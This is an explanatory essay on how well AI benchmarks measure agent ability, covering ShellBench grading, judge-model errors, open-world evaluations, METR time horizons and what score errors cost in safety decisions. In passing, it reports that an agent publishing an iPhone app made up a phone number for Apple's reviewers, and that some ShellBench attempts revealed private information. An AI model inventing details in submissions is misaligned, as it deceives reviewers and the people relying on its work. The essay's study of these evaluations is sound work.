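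The December results cover 19 models and five harnesses. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate across three settings for how much a model reasons, at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9%. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 66.4%, compared with 50.5% at its lowest setting.

One ShellBench task is to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that settled the budget and timing. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email reveals that it is closed for a private event. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name the files. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, defends the strict standard because one missing requirement can make work unusable. That is a good reason when an agent reconciles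 payments, but leaving out the file names would not have made the choice of restaurant less usable to the group.

Strict grading can hide high accuracy on individual requirements, as with the multi-part questions about simple mechanisms. If a model must meet all eight requirements to pass and independently meets each one 94% of the time, it passes only 61% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. If its chance of passing had been 62.5% on every task, these figures would have been about 95% and 24%. It therefore seems dependable on roughly half the tasks, unable to do perhaps a quarter, and erratic on the rest. Someone who uses it for the same few jobs every week could find it much better or much worse than its average suggests.

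#### Errors by the judge

An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. To check its grading, Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of individual requirements without seeing its verdicts. The human graders disagreed with 16 of its 80 failing verdicts and 12 of its 198 passing ones.

It isn't clear whether the published pass rates are too high or too low, because the researchers did not have people grade whole tasks. The judge was wrong more often when it failed a requirement than when it approved one, which could make the rates too low. But a task passes only if the judge approves every requirement, and any of those approvals could be mistaken. If 6% of approvals are wrong and these errors are spread evenly, a passed task with eight requirements has a 39% chance of containing at least one mistaken approval, though the errors are probably not spread so evenly.

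Reviewers also considered difficulty when they selected the tasks, after seeing attempts by two strong models, so the tasks are not a random sample of what people ask for. A pass rate of 62.5% therefore doesn't mean that an assistant fails three in eight ordinary requests. Some of the benchmark's builders also have a commercial or professional interest in the field. The company Parsewave makes training tasks for AI labs, and several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses tested.

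### Why benchmarks can understate ability

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can err in both directions. They overstate ability partly because anything precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. They can understate it for three reasons:

- An agent may fail because of an obstacle that has nothing to do with the skill in question, such as a website's test for robots. A person could remove the obstacle in a single trial, but not in hundreds.
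- Evaluators can't afford to give an agent a large budget on every task. When a researcher at Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, the experiment cost about $20,000.
- An average over many tasks does not show what an agent can achieve under favorable conditions.

Faulty tests are another cause. Benchmarks like SWE-bench take their tests from real code changes, and OpenAI points out that programmers wrote those tests to check one particular solution, so they can reject a different solution that also works. METR's maintainers checked a small set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected an acceptable change on only one issue.

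Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one long task in a real setting, help it past incidental obstacles and study its behavior closely. In their first evaluation, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It had to write the code, prepare a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

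The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing the app accounted for $25 of that, and the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A benchmark that tested only coding would not have shown that an agent could get through the rest of the process.

A single success is weak evidence of reliability, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that manages such a task only one time in twenty could still succeed on its first attempt. The experiment shows that it is possible for an agent to publish an app, and development is cheap enough that someone could afford many failures.

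### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a person, which is expensive to measure. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In the January 2026 revision, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

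The shortage of long tasks made the results very uncertain as models improved. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no improvement on the previous leader's horizon of roughly five hours, while the upper end would mean a thirteenfold increase. The test had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once.

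In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too low. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is close to Cotra's original prediction. The comparison is loose because the two sets of tasks differ, but it shows that results from a nearly saturated test can mislead even people who know the test well.

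A model with a horizon of 27 hours may not reliably finish a day's work. If it were equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, the earlier formula for horizon length would apply with hours in place of steps. The model would then succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

The estimate also applies only to tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for reinforcement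 learning. Progress may be slower on work that is harder to check, but there is less data about it.

#### Tasks from an AI company's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed tasks that the company's researchers gave them in daily work. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

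These results are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. Under the same assumption of a constant chance of failure, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 93% of three-hour tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from less complete instructions and output that is harder to check. If so, scores on METR's tasks overstate how often models succeed in ordinary research.

Other reasons are possible. Researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Someone who already knows the code needs less time, so a task that counts as three hours at OpenAI might take METR's testers much longer. METR's 27-hour figure is for the best public model, while OpenAI's figures cover whatever models its researchers were using. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same agents on both sets of tasks and time the tasks the same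 way.

A company can also describe the same system very differently depending on whether it reports typical or best results. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours, because an agent can complete some long tasks and still fail at many shorter ones.

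### What each error costs in a safety decision

If a score overstates competence, people may rely on a system that fails. Suppose a company saves b dollars whenever an agent completes a task and loses c dollars whenever it fails without anyone noticing. With a success rate of p, the average gain per task is

p · b − (1 − p) · c,

which is positive only if p is greater than c / (b + c). If a success saves $100 and an unnoticed failure costs $1,000, the agent has to succeed more than 91% of the time. A company that trusts a benchmark score of 95% would expect to gain $45 per task. If the true success rate on its own work is 80%, it loses $120 per task instead.

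Checking the agent's work can prevent some of these losses, but a high score gives people a reason to check less. Those who do check may look only for correctness and miss safety problems. On ShellBench, 11.2% of attempts that met every requirement for correct work still broke a safety requirement, for instance by revealing private information. The resulting harm is harder to judge. In one task about picking up a child from school, 646 of 846 attempts failed a requirement to account for the pickup, but an agent could fail it just by leaving the pickup out of its plan.

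If a score understates competence, people may miss a dangerous ability. Suppose an agent can break into a certain kind of computer system in 2% of attempts. A benchmark that allows one attempt per system would report a score of 2%, which looks harmless. An attacker who can try 100 times, with the same independent chance each time, would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%.

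The attacker might also have better tools than the evaluators, or step in when the agent gets stuck. The damage could then happen before anyone had prepared for it. Kapoor and colleagues see early warning as a main purpose of open-world evaluations, because institutions need time to adapt. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, since agents might soon be able to flood the App Store with submissions.

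Overstating a dangerous ability can also lead to restrictions that block useful work, and understating ordinary competence can keep people from using a system that would help them. Always choosing the lower estimate doesn't avoid the worse error in both kinds of decision, because it guards against relying on an incompetent agent but makes it easier to miss a dangerous one. To decide whether to rely on an agent, an evaluator needs its typical success rate on the intended work, with strict grading and no help. To decide whether it is dangerous, the evaluator needs the best result it can achieve with a large budget, good tools and human assistance. ShellBench's rule that every requirement must be met suits the first decision, but it would be a poor way to judge whether an agent could help someone carry out an attack.

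Safety decisions must also account for models that outsiders can't test. In November, METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic, using internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the results could fit a steady rate of progress only if unreleased models were excluded. Regulators who see only public scores may therefore underestimate what the leading companies' systems can already do, even if every score is accurate.
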